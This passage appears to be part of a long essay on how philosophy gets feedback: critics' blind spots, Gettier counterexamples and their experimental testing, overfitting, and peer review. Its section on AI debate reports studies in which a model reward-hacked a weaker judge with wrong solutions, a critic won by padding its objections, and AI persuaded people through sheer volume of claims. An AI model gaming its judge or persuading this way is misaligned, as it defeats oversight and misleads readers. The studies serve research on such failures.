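An illustration with invented numbers shows how much a shared blind spot can matter. Suppose that in each round of criticism, a false claim has a 0.3 probability of being eliminated and a true claim only 0.05, since critics sometimes defeat a true claim too. The chances of surviving ten rounds are:

- for a true claim, (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60
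- for a false claim, (1 − 0.3)¹⁰ = 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

A true claim is therefore about 21 times as likely to survive ten rounds as a false one, even though no single round is very reliable.

Suppose that 30 percent of false claims fall in a blind spot that all the critics share, so nobody objects to them. A false claim then survives with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.32, and the ratio drops to 0.60/0.32, or about 1.9 to 1. If only one in ten of the claims that people put forward is true, the blind spot lowers the share of surviving claims that are true from 70 percent to 17 percent.

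More criticism from the same people doesn't solve this problem. If *t* and *f* are the probabilities of eliminating a true and a false claim in one round, and *b* is the proportion of false claims in the blind spot, the ratio after *n* rounds is

(1 − *t*)ⁿ / [*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ].

With the numbers above, this never reaches 2. It peaks in the seventh round and then declines, because the critics still eliminate an occasional true claim but can't detect the false ones in their blind spot. By the twenty-fourth round, a false claim is more likely to survive than a true one.

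Different critics help much more. The table compares ten rounds of criticism from different sets of people, each with a blind spot that covers 30 percent of false claims.

| Critics | False claims that survive | Ratio in favour of truth |
|---|---|---|
| No blind spot | 2.8% | 21 to 1 |
| All share one blind spot | 32% | 1.9 to 1 |
| Two groups with unrelated blind spots, five rounds each | 17% | 3.4 to 1 |
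| Ten critics with unrelated blind spots, one round each | 9.5% | 6.3 to 1 |

A department that wants to catch its own mistakes should therefore prefer one visitor from another tradition to another round of comments from colleagues who trained together. However, a visitor who doesn't know the subject may defeat more true claims through misunderstanding. The visitor's blind spots will also probably overlap somewhat with the department's, because they have all chosen to study philosophy.

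Another assumption in the illustration is that critics defeat false claims six times as often as true ones. Nobody has measured this ratio for philosophy. The assumption is reasonable for claims that an argument is valid, but much less certain for claims about free will. If critics defeated true and false claims equally often, surviving criticism would be no evidence of truth, however many critics there were.

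### What else the seminar rewards

Seminars also reward qualities that have little to do with good arguments. A speaker may get away with a confident but bad reply because the chair has to move on to the next question, while a speaker who thinks of a good reply after the seminar gets no credit for it. Rank matters too. A graduate student may hesitate to press a professor who will later write references, and an audience may take a weak objection seriously because somebody famous raised it. Some audiences are too polite to tell speakers much of what they think is wrong with the paper.

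Mercier and Sperber cite somewhat reassuring experimental evidence that group members judge who is clever by the strength of the arguments they hear, rather than judging arguments by who seems clever. But people in experiments are mostly strangers with little at stake, whereas members of a department know each other's reputations and will go on working together.

Seminars can also teach students who want to avoid embarrassment to claim very little, because a bold theory of blame is easier to object to than the observation that theories of blame face difficulties. Students can raise objections without offering a theory, so years of this could make them much better at finding faults than at developing answers of their own.

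Philosophers can reply that the seminar is only one stage. Most papers go on to a slower written exchange, including comments from journal referees, which corrects some of these faults. A writer can take a week over a reply, a reader can check whether it answers the objection, and anonymity can hide who is famous. Written exchange does less to correct shared blind spots, because a paper's readers have often had much the same training as the people who heard it.

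### AI critics and debate

AI developers have tried to turn this kind of exchange into a training signal. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, and the one that convinces the judge gets the reward. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, because a judge who could not have found a flaw alone could recognise it once an opponent pointed it out.

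Early tests had mixed results. Researchers often compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges did better with debate, at least when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Human advisers caused many of the judges' mistakes by obscuring the relevant evidence. But debate helped most clearly when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, perhaps partly because it led them to quote the text. This would help little in philosophy, where the judge can usually read everything the debaters can.

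Most early studies did not train the debaters. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on difficult mathematics problems. The model writes a solution and then, acting as critic, writes an objection to it. A weaker model reads both and votes eight times on whether the solution is correct. If six votes are in favour, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. Training pushes the model to do better in both roles. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

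Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell, which developers call reward hacking. With a critic, the judge's accuracy held roughly steady for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when the reward came from the correct answers. With the critic, the model's accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters more than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key could not tell when to stop training.

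Kenton and colleagues got this result only after limiting the length of the critic's objections. In early trials the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every time, whether or not the solution was right. They think debate training probably leads to this by default. The solver and critic were also the same model, so they may well share blind spots, and the experiment was not designed to find errors that both miss.

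Objections also do little good if the judge notes them without checking them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. A critic helped the weaker judge in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues say they do not know whether the result holds where no program can check the answer.

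People seem to benefit from debate more consistently than weaker AI judges do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments, choosing participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, though they still chose the wrong one of two answers more than two times in five. A single adviser made no significant difference. Debate helped some AI judges, did nothing for most and made a few less accurate.

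Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss a debate before giving a final answer. Accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in panels of seven judges drawn from five models, and fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent in panels of seven copies of one model, though that drop could be due to chance. Judges in the minority gave up correct answers about twice as often as incorrect ones in the uniform panels, but gave up incorrect answers more often in the mixed panels. This roughly matches the survival calculation, although the models in the mixed panels were also more accurate to begin with.

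### Debating questions without known answers

All these experiments used questions with known answers, because otherwise researchers could not have told whether the judges improved. If two AI systems debated free will and the judge changed sides, researchers could measure how much the judge's view had changed but not whether the new view was closer to the truth.

In mid-2024, the philosopher Max Noichl informally tested whether debates simulated with several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, were any good as philosophy. He reports in *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* that the debates were "extremely stereotypical". The models mostly repeated commonplaces and failed to come up with new patterns of argument. This evidence is now dated. Noichl added a note that a model released a few weeks later had caught a trick in one of his examples, and current models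 reason far better. But one possible cause of the stereotyped debates could remain in better models, since a system can often win with familiar arguments and doesn't need to find new ones.

Winning an argument is also weak evidence of being right. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change strangers' opinions on British policy questions. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more.

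The AI systems' advantage apparently came from volume. They wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied almost at once. When the researchers limited an AI system to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell which claims were false. Most of the effect had worn off five to ten months later.

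Nobody argued back in those conversations, and a defender of debate can say that doing so is an opponent's job. An opponent should help with claims that the judge can check. But the critic in the mathematics experiment also won by writing more until the researchers stopped it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that rhetorical tricks such as jargon and padding shifted people's verdicts on AI debates by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them.

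Developers who want to use debate in philosophy could limit the length of objections, draw critics from several models and reward a critic only for defects that the judge can confirm. A judge can reread an essay and confirm that "could" changes meaning between two paragraphs, or that a quotation is inaccurate. These rules would train the part of argumentative skill that seminars train best. They would exclude objections to the premises themselves, because rereading an essay cannot show that a premise about free will is false, and a critic rewarded for such objections would learn which premises the judge already finds implausible.

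## Counterexamples as a test of theories

A single counterexample can refute a theory. If the theory is that everything of some kind has a certain feature, a counterexample is a thing of that kind that lacks the feature. Philosophers use counterexamples in every part of the subject, but the most famous series concerns knowledge.

### Sixty years of defining knowledge

By the middle of the twentieth century, many philosophers held that knowledge is justified true belief. On this definition, people know that a shop is open if they believe it is, they are right, and they have good reason to believe it. Someone who guesses correctly does not know, because they have no good reason for their belief.

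In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a paper of under three pages with two counterexamples to the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. In the first, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and although he doesn't realise it, he too has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good reason for it, but most philosophers agreed with Gettier that he does not know it. In the second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, choosing the city at random. Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so Smith's belief is again true.

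If these verdicts are right, philosophers learned that a belief can rest on good reasons and still be true only by coincidence.

In both of Gettier's cases, Smith reasons from something false, that Jones will get the job or that Jones owns a Ford. Later in 1963, Michael Clark responded to these cases by proposing that a belief is knowledge only if all the grounds for it are true. This condition ruled out a feature the two cases share without explaining why it matters, and it proved both too strict and too lenient. To see why it is too strict, suppose a speaker counts 53 people in a room and infers that her 100 handouts will be enough. If she has miscounted and there are 52, her premise is false, but surely she still knows that she has enough.

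The fake barns case, which Alvin Goldman published in 1976, suggests that the ban is also too lenient. Henry is driving through the countryside, sees a barn in good light and believes it is a barn. He is right, but the district is full of papier-mâché facades that look like barns from the road, and he happens to be looking at the only real barn. Most philosophers who discussed the case judged that Henry does not know he is seeing a barn. Yet he doesn't seem to reason from a false premise, because he simply sees the barn. The case showed that coincidence can come from a person's surroundings as well as from their reasoning.

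Several philosophers, including Ernest Sosa and Duncan Pritchard, then proposed that knowledge requires a "safe" belief, one that could not easily have been false. This one condition handles every case so far, so it was more than an ad hoc fix. Henry could easily have looked at a facade, and Smith could easily have had nine coins in his pocket, but the speaker could not easily have run out of handouts.

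Pritchard discussed a counterexample to safety in 2012. A man reads the temperature of a room from a broken thermometer whose reading fluctuates at random. Each time he looks, a hidden helper adjusts the heating until the room matches the reading. His beliefs could not easily be false, but he doesn't seem to know the temperature. Pritchard added the requirement that the person's own ability must contribute enough to the belief being true. This excludes the man with the thermometer, but it is hard to say how much is enough. A visitor who asks a passer-by for directions can come to know the way, although the passer-by deserves most of the credit.

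Linda Zagzebski explained in 1994 why so many repairs to the definition of knowledge fail. If a definition allows a false belief to meet every condition except truth, a counterexample can be built in two steps. It starts with a belief that meets those conditions but is false through bad luck, then adds good luck that makes the belief true. The belief now satisfies the definition but is true only by coincidence. This is the most general lesson of the series because it also applies to definitions that nobody has yet proposed.

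### Why this loop comes close to direct feedback

Gettier's argument involves three claims: every justified true belief is knowledge, Smith has a justified true belief, and Smith does not know. They cannot all be true, so anyone who accepts the last two has to give up the definition of knowledge as justified true belief.

Judging a case takes minutes, and a student can do it as well as a professor can. Authors can also test their own theories before anyone else does. Goldman's barn case counted against a theory he had published nine years earlier. By changing one detail at a time, a critic can find out which details affect the verdict. If the facades disappear from Henry's district, he seems to know that he is seeing a barn, so the facades must be the reason for the verdict that he doesn't know.

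Testing a theory against a counterexample resembles checking a forecast against a rain gauge, except that the claim that Smith does not know is itself an intuition. Acting out a case would not help, because anyone who watched the person with the stopped clock would still have to judge whether that person knew the time. As Williamson points out, such a judgment is based on perception, so doubts about the method of cases cannot be limited to imagined cases.

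Some philosophers deny that the verdicts rest on intuition at all. Horvath defends the view that philosophers argue for them. Gettier does give a reason for his verdict. The coins in Smith's own pocket make his belief true, but he bases it on the coins in Jones's pocket. This supports the verdict only if such a mismatch prevents knowledge, and people who doubt the verdict may doubt that too.

### Who shares the verdicts

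Experimenters can at least measure how many people agree with a verdict. In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001) gave students at Rutgers University a story about Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for years. Bob therefore thinks that she drives an American car. He doesn't know that her Buick was stolen and that she replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Only 17 of 66 Western students (26 percent) said that Bob "really knows" that Jill drives an American car, compared with 13 of 23 East Asian students (57 percent) and 14 of 23 students with family origins in India, Pakistan or Bangladesh (61 percent). If philosophers' verdicts were peculiar to one culture, it would be unclear why they should reveal what knowledge is.

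This result has not held up well. When Kim and Yuan (2015) repeated the study for *No Cross-Cultural Differences in the Gettier Car Case Intuition*, they found no such differences. Stich himself helped run larger studies. In one, *Gettier Across Cultures* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2015), researchers questioned 521 people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan in their own languages. In one story, Paul's wife is late home. A hospital tells him that it has admitted a woman with her name, and he rushes out. The patient is somebody else, but his wife has had a heart attack and is in a different hospital. The researchers asked whether Paul knows that his wife is in hospital.

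Participants answered two versions of this question. The first asked whether Paul knew. The second asked whether he knew, or felt he knew but didn't actually know. On the second version, between 65 and 95 percent denied knowledge, depending on the country and the story, and the countries did not differ significantly. On the first, only about a third of the Bengali speakers in India denied it. Machery and colleagues suggest that the usual Bengali word for knowing covers some of what English speakers call believing. That is plausible, but the majority verdict among Bengali speakers still depended on how the researchers asked the question.

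The analysis covered only 245 of the 521 people, because the researchers left out anyone who thought the main character's belief was unjustified in any of the stories. They needed some exclusion like this, since a case with an unjustified belief does not test the definition, but it means the results describe fewer than half of those recruited.

In *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, Machery, Stich and colleagues used the hospital story in 23 countries and 17 languages and analysed answers from 2,230 people. Answers to the simple question varied by location but not by gender. With other characteristics held equal, the odds of denying knowledge were 3.7 times as high in Britain as in France. If half of the French participants denied it, the British figure would be nearly four in five. People who solved all three problems on the Cognitive Reflection Test had twice the odds of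 denying knowledge as those who solved none. Philosophers do well on this test, so careful thinking may lead people towards the philosophers' verdict, although other differences between high and low scorers could explain the link.

These studies make it unlikely that Gettier's verdict is merely a Western habit. But Paul reasons from a false premise, so his case tests only the start of the series. The fake barns verdict is much less secure. David Colaço and colleagues found in 2014 that lay people tended to say that someone in Henry's position does know. Epistemologists tended to say the same when other researchers gave them such cases. Philosophers had for decades used the verdict that Henry doesn't know to reject definitions, but it may never have had the support that textbooks reported.

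Philosophers also differ from other academics. *Expert or Esoteric?* (Starmans and Friedman 2020) reports two studies with more than 1,500 academics in seven disciplines. The other academics judged much as lay people did, and both groups attributed knowledge in some Gettier cases where philosophers did not. A reminder that the person in the story could be mistaken made both groups much less willing to attribute knowledge, but it did not affect the philosophers. Philosophers' judgments were therefore more stable here than in the experiments on moral dilemmas.

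The difference has several possible explanations. Training may help philosophers see what knowledge requires. It may also teach students which answer to give, or students who disagree with the standard verdicts may be more likely to leave the subject. The philosopher Brian Leiter was not surprised by the difference, and asked what work philosophers would be doing if their concept just matched the ordinary one (Leiter (2020), in *Is the philosopher’s concept of knowledge an outlier?*). *Not Esoteric, Just Fallible* (2020), a reply to Starmans and Friedman, argues that philosophical reflection can clarify the concept of knowledge even though it sometimes goes wrong. Physicists also disagree with lay people about how objects move, but they can drop something and show who is right. Without such a test, the difference alone does not show which group judges better.

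### When to reject the verdict instead

Since verdicts can be wrong, philosophers need a way to decide when to keep a theory and reject the verdict. Most use some version of reflective equilibrium, a method that Nelson Goodman described for rules of inference in the 1950s and John Rawls later named and applied to ethics. A philosopher starts with judgments about cases and looks for a principle that fits them. If the principle conflicts with a judgment, the philosopher gives up whichever is less credible given everything else they believe, and repeats this until the principles and judgments agree. For example, people once judged that whales were fish, and gave up this judgment when a better classification of animals conflicted with it.

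An example with invented numbers shows how a philosopher might weigh a verdict. Suppose she gives a theory odds of four to one, or 80 percent, and a case then yields a verdict against it. If such verdicts occur 5 percent of the time when the theory is true and 50 percent of the time when it is false, the odds fall by a factor of ten, to 0.4 to one, or 29 percent. A second, independent verdict of the same strength would reduce the probability to about 4 percent. But if the second case repeats the first with different names, any mistake in the first verdict will probably recur, so the probability should stay near 29 percent, and a hundred stories like Gettier's may be little better evidence than one.

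Nobody has real numbers for any of this, so philosophers weigh verdicts by judgment. Carlsmith notes that intuitions get substantial but limited weight, that the simplicity and appeal of the principles also count, and that two philosophers can end up endorsing different ways of reconciling intuitions and principles. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich add that the outcome may depend on the order in which people encounter the examples and arguments. Two groups could each reason carefully, reach a stable set of views and find the other group's views plainly wrong.

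### Fitting theories to mistaken verdicts

In *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024), Williamson argues that philosophers fit their theories too closely to verdicts about cases. He compares this to the statistical mistake of overfitting. A sufficiently complicated equation can pass through any finite set of measurements, including wrong ones. Suppose *y* always equals *x*, and a scientist measures *y* at *x* = 0, 1, 2 and 3 but misreads the value at *x* = 2 as 3. A cubic equation passes exactly through all four points, but at *x* = 4 it predicts −2 instead of 4. The best-fitting straight line misses every point slightly but predicts 4.5. The misread value also lies furthest from this line, so the scientist can see which measurement to check.

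Williamson sees the same mistake in the search for a definition of knowledge. When a definition let in too much, philosophers added a condition, and when it excluded too much, they added an alternative, until the definitions were so complicated that ordinary speakers could hardly follow them. Each new version fitted the old cases and then failed on the next one. Epistemologists have accumulated scores of standard cases, and some verdicts on them are probably wrong. If 60 verdicts each had an independent 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be below 5 percent. If a theory had to agree with all of them, a true theory would almost certainly be rejected.

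Careful thought may not remove these errors. Williamson traces many of them to heuristics, which are quick rules that people apply without noticing. One such rule is that small changes don't matter. By this rule, someone who takes a single step in London is still in London, which is nearly always right. But if the rule is applied often enough, it implies that nobody could walk out of London. Everyone who uses the rule makes the same mistake, so comparing their judgments does not expose it.

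Williamson rejects the view that Gettier's verdicts are errors too and that knowledge is justified true belief. Brian Weatherson made a related suggestion in 2003. Williamson argues that defenders of the view would have to identify the heuristic behind the verdict, show that people use it, show how it produces the verdict, and explain why the word "know" refers to justified true belief when people do not use it that way. He knows of no promising attempt to do so.

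Williamson also argues against the definition without relying on a verdict about one story. Suppose that anyone with a justified belief in *q* also has a justified belief in "*q* or *p*", whatever *p* is. Then the definition would count someone with a single justified false belief *q* as knowing "*q* or *p*" for every truth *p*, including truths they have no evidence for. That would make knowledge an odd, artificial category. He says the supposition is a simplification, but the result is still a reason to reject the definition. He thinks there is no correct definition of the kind philosophers wanted, so they have not thrown one away.

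Other philosophers have questioned the comparison with statistics. One reader of Leiter's *Williamson “the bullet-biter”* (2025) objected that a theory of meaning should explain a robust pattern in how people use words, and that dismissing the pattern as a mistake is unjustified. Another suggested that if a simple theory conflicts with firm verdicts and no good alternative exists, it may be right to accept neither. A geometer who doubted one of Euclid's axioms but knew of no other geometry could reasonably have suspended judgment.

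Philosophers also disagree about when a theory has too many adjustable parts. In *Comments on Timothy Williamson’s ‘Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy’*, Kit Fine defends a theory of meaning that Williamson accuses of overfitting, arguing that a part of a theory is not adjustable if its value is fixed, as the speed of light is. Williamson replies in his *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* that theorists can still change their guesses to suit the data if nobody knows the value. Pritchard's requirement that a true belief owe "enough" to ability raises the same question. How much is enough may have a definite answer, but until somebody finds it, defenders can adjust the requirement to suit each new case.

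A preference for simple theories also works better against scattered errors than against shared ones. If the scientist's instrument had read 1 too high every time, the measurements would have been 1, 2, 3 and 4, which lie on a straight line. The simplest equation would have fitted them and given no sign of the mistake. Verdicts that come from a universal heuristic could share an error in the same way. Philosophers need evidence from outside the set of verdicts to detect such an error, such as psychological research into how people make them.

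### What AI systems could contribute

Zagzebski's method is mechanical enough for a language model to follow. Given a new definition of knowledge, a model could write hundreds of stories that might refute it, varying the people, the setting and the source of luck, and give philosophers the few that differ in ways that matter. Philosophers now depend on somebody happening to think of the right case. The fake barn case, for example, appeared thirteen years after Gettier's paper.

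If a philosopher states a theory precisely enough, a program can also search small formal models for contradictions or strange consequences, such as the one Williamson found in the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Developers could use these checks as a reward in training, because the result does not depend on anyone's opinion of the theory.

Verdicts are the difficult part. The claim that Henry does not know he is seeing a barn appears many times in a model's training data, so the model may repeat it even though many people, including specialists, would disagree. Its answer would then repeat the textbooks and could not count as independent support for them. Asking the same model about a thousand new cases would not solve the problem, for the same reason that a thousand similar stories do not.

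Models' verdicts can also depend on wording. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in 2025 that most of the models they tested were biased towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so their advice changed when the question was reversed. Newer models may be more consistent. Developers can train for consistency by asking the same question in many ways and rewarding matching answers, though a model's consistent answers, like a philosopher's, can still be wrong.

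Overfitting is easier to test. Developers could give a model half of a large set of human verdicts, ask it for a short theory of knowledge, and score the theory on the other half. A theory with a special clause for every known case would do badly. However, a large network might predict the verdicts very well without any short theory, since modern AI models often predict new data accurately despite having enormous numbers of adjustable parts. In *Biting Bullets*, Daniel Greco summarises Williamson's answer that philosophers usually want understanding more than prediction. In any case, the score would measure how well a theory predicts what people say about knowledge, including any mistakes they share.

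A more promising use of easily generated cases is to look for sets of verdicts that cannot all be true. The walk out of London is one example, and a model could search for others by changing a story in small steps until people's answers at the two ends conflict with what they said about each step. Such a conflict proves that at least one verdict is wrong, even if no one knows the right answer. Philosophers would still have to decide which verdict to reject, but they would know that the mistake is somewhere in that set.

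## Publication, refereeing and standing among peers

A philosopher who thinks of a new counterexample usually tries to publish it. An editor and referees judge the paper, and other philosophers judge it again when they decide whether to cite it or hire its author. These verdicts affect a career far more than a seminar does. Many of them also leave public records, which makes them easier for developers to turn into a reward for AI systems than a tutor's comments are.

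### From submission to citation

According to the *Peer Review Policy* of the online journal Ergo, an area editor first reads each paper without knowing who wrote it, and rejects it if its chance of acceptance seems to be below 50 percent. Editors reject about two thirds of papers at this stage. The editor should decide within two weeks and has to give only a brief justification.

The remaining papers go to referees, who are outside philosophers and do not know the author's name either. The editor should obtain at least two reports and decide within six weeks, but can reject a paper after a single negative report. Referees must justify their recommendations, but the policy says their job is to "evaluate submissions, not improve them", whereas a tutor's job is mostly to improve a student's work. Referees have to tell the author what to change only if they recommend revisions. Once a paper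 has been revised and resubmitted, the editor can only recommend accepting or rejecting it.

PJIP (2024), a project that collects statistics on philosophy journals, found an average acceptance rate of 21 percent at 50 journals in 2023. The rate was far lower at the most prestigious journals, such as The Philosophical Review (2.2 percent) and Ethics (1.5 percent). The waiting times for journal decisions in this table are also PJIP averages, each based on 20 to 27 journals.

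| Stage | Typical wait | What the author usually learns |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection by the editor alone | 14 days | That the editor thought the paper unlikely to succeed |
| Verdict after refereeing | 95 days | The referees' main objections |
| Publication after acceptance | 91 days | Nothing new |
| Citation | Often years | That somebody found the paper worth mentioning |

Most papers submitted to a leading journal never reach a referee. Daily Nous' *Philosophy's Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025) reports the results for 403 papers that The Journal of Philosophy received in the first half of 2025. By July the journal's editors had rejected 192 without referees and 63 with comments, asked for revisions to nine and accepted one. Leading journals rarely accept a paper before its author has revised it, so the single acceptance is less bad than it looks. Still, the 192 rejected without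 referees were nearly three quarters of the papers decided, and their authors had probably learned little about what was wrong with their work.

Journals differ greatly in how often they give authors comments. Authors who responded to the APA Journal Survey received comments on 53 percent of the submissions they reported for *The Journal of Philosophy* and 98 percent for *Erkenntnis*, another general journal. These authors are not a representative sample. For example, 13 percent of the reports on *The Journal of Philosophy* describe an immediate acceptance, which is very rare according to the journal's own figures.

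Referees' comments can be valuable when they arrive. One philosopher told Leiter Reports (2023) that about 90 percent of referees had been helpful, and another said that preparing to face referees was an essential part of quality control. If so, much of the benefit comes before submission, when authors look for objections a referee would raise.

Citations are the last feedback an author gets on a paper, and the least informative. The author has to read the citing paper to find out whether it accepts the argument, attacks it or only lists the paper among several others. Philosophers often cite a paper for decades because they think it contains an instructive mistake.

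### How much a referee's verdict reveals

If referees respond to the quality of a paper, two referees of the same paper should tend to agree. Lee and Schunn (2011), in *Social Biases and Solutions for Procedural Objectivity*, noted that the large literature on peer review had left out philosophy. In the fields it had covered, referees agreed on the criteria but often disagreed about whether a given manuscript met them.

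The blog post *reproducible peer review* gives figures for one neuroscience journal from a study by Peter Rothwell and Christopher Martyn. Two referees reviewed each of 179 papers, and 61 percent of the reviews were favourable. The two referees agreed on only slightly more papers than the roughly 94 (52.5 percent) expected if each had approved 61 percent at random.

Researchers usually correct for such lucky agreement with the formula

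(*pₐ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*),

where *pₐ* is the share of papers on which the referees agree and *pₑ* is the share expected by chance. If referees at this journal had agreed on 60 percent of papers, they would have scored only 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Wray (2025), in *Is the Lack of Inter-referee Reliability a Threat to the Effectiveness of Peer Review?*, argues that low agreement among referees does not make peer review ineffective. An editor may want a Kant scholar and a logician to read the same paper because they will notice different things. High agreement would not prove much either. The Unjournal's *Unjournal data update* notes that evaluators may agree because they have similar prejudices or misread a paper in the same way.

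Choosing referees with different views helps only if the editor waits for both. Lee and Schunn surveyed editors of 17 general philosophy journals, and 63 percent said they sometimes based a decision on one report. Negative reports also carried more weight than positive ones. About 40 percent of the editors said they never or rarely accepted a paper with a negative report, but only 20 percent said they did not reject papers with a positive one.

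Philosophers may be harsher judges than other academics. Lee and Schunn examined reviews for a 2007 cognitive science conference and found inflammatory comments in 13 percent of the philosophy reviews and 7 percent of the psychology reviews. The conference, which had no quota to enforce, rejected 41 percent of philosophy papers and 20 percent of psychology papers. Philosophers may apply stricter standards, or they may have sent weaker papers to a conference where most participants were psychologists.

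The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell worries that referees reject papers merely because they can think of objections. In Daily Nous' *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They're Reviewing* (2023), he suggests that they first ask what is interesting and original about a paper. Nearly every substantial philosophical claim faces objections, so such referees would favour papers that claim little. One Daily Nous reader doubted that a journal would now accept W. V. Quine's "Two Dogmas of Empiricism", among the most influential papers of the twentieth century, because parts of it are sloppy.

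Even unreliable referees can improve what a journal publishes. Suppose one submission in ten is excellent, and a referee recommends 70 percent of excellent papers and 20 percent of the others. If the journal requires two independent recommendations, it accepts 49 percent of the excellent papers and 4 percent of the rest. Excellent papers then make up 58 percent of what it publishes. But it also rejects about half of the excellent papers, so a rejection lowers the chance that a paper is excellent only from 10 percent to about 6. An author therefore learns very little from an unexplained rejection.

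Authors respond by submitting elsewhere. If everyone submits to up to four such journals in turn, 93 percent of the excellent papers and 15 percent of the others eventually appear, and the share of published papers that are excellent drops to 41 percent. Readers cannot see how many attempts a paper took. Jonathan Weisberg, while managing editor of Ergo, pointed out on Daily Nous that several earlier referees have probably assessed a published paper, but their opinions never become public.

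"Excellent" in this calculation could stand for any quality that referees notice. They can notice an invalid step, an old idea presented as new or a misreading of Kant. But a referee is in no better position than the rest of the profession to judge whether the conclusion is true.

### Jobs, rankings and reputations

A hiring committee with hundreds of applications cannot read everything the applicants have written, so it relies on where they studied, where they have published and who recommends them, which mostly reflect earlier judgments by other philosophers. Departments are also ranked by reputation. In the Philosophical Gourmet Report, the best-known ranking in the English-speaking world, philosophers score each department from 0 to 5 based on a list of its staff.

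The clearest figures on prestige and placement come from other fields. In 2015 Aaron Clauset, Samuel Arbesman and Daniel Larremore traced where nearly 19,000 academics in computer science, business and history had earned their doctorates. Depending on the field, a quarter of the institutions had trained 71 to 86 percent of tenure-track faculty, and only 9 to 14 percent of faculty worked at a more prestigious institution than the one that trained them. This could reflect bias, better training or prestigious universities choosing the strongest students. These causes can't be separated from the pattern alone, and the same is true of Collins's chains of eminent teachers and pupils.

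Lee and Schunn describe a 1982 experiment in which the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took articles that prestigious psychology journals had already published and resubmitted them to the same journals under invented names from obscure institutions. The journals rejected eight of the nine articles they did not recognise, often for "serious methodological flaws". The result is at least as good evidence of inconsistent refereeing as of prestige bias, though people often cite it as proof of the latter. The sample was small, and these journals normally rejected 80 percent of submissions, so unbiased referees judging the articles afresh might well have rejected as many.

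Many philosophy journals hide authors' names to prevent prestige bias. In the 2011 survey, 90 percent hid them from referees but only about 19 percent hid them from editors. Once a paper is published, readers can see who wrote it. Neil Levy, in *Philosophy, Bullshit, and Peer Review*, argues that the author, the journal and other people's reactions rationally affect how good a paper seems. A puzzling passage by someone with a record of deep work probably deserves a second reading. But if many readers reason this way, their favorable judgments of the paper are not independent.

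Philosophers rarely have to convince people outside their field, except when they apply for some research grants. For *How Professors Think* (2009), the sociologist Michèle Lamont studied panels in which scholars from several disciplines ranked proposals together. Historians largely agreed about what good work in their field looked like, but philosophy was a problem case. In passages that Lee and Schunn quote, programme officers urged panellists to stay open-minded about philosophy, which Lamont thought came close to a plea for affirmative action. Several panellists believed that philosophers live in a world apart, fail to explain why their work matters or do increasingly sterile work. Some also said that scholars in other fields have trouble evaluating philosophy and that philosophers consider them unqualified to do so.

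Funding panels are more independent of philosophy than referees are. However, the panellists' complaints were about whether the work mattered and whether they could follow it, and they were poorly placed to judge whether the arguments succeeded. Nguyen's account of cognitive islands would predict this.

### Whether standing tracks quality

There is a good case that standing tracks quality in the long run. Two referees may miss a mistake, but a well-known paper has thousands of readers, many of whom would gain from refuting it. Philosophers also come to recognize some good work that was neglected at first. People who give bad recommendations suffer the consequences, because a department may employ a weak philosopher for thirty years, and a supervisor who praises every student loses credibility. Gettier was little known and published almost nothing else, yet his short paper changed the study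 of knowledge because readers could check it for themselves.

The case for trusting peer judgment is strongest for argumentative skill. If philosophers cannot tell which theory of free will is true, having more of them read a paper for longer will not necessarily help them find out.

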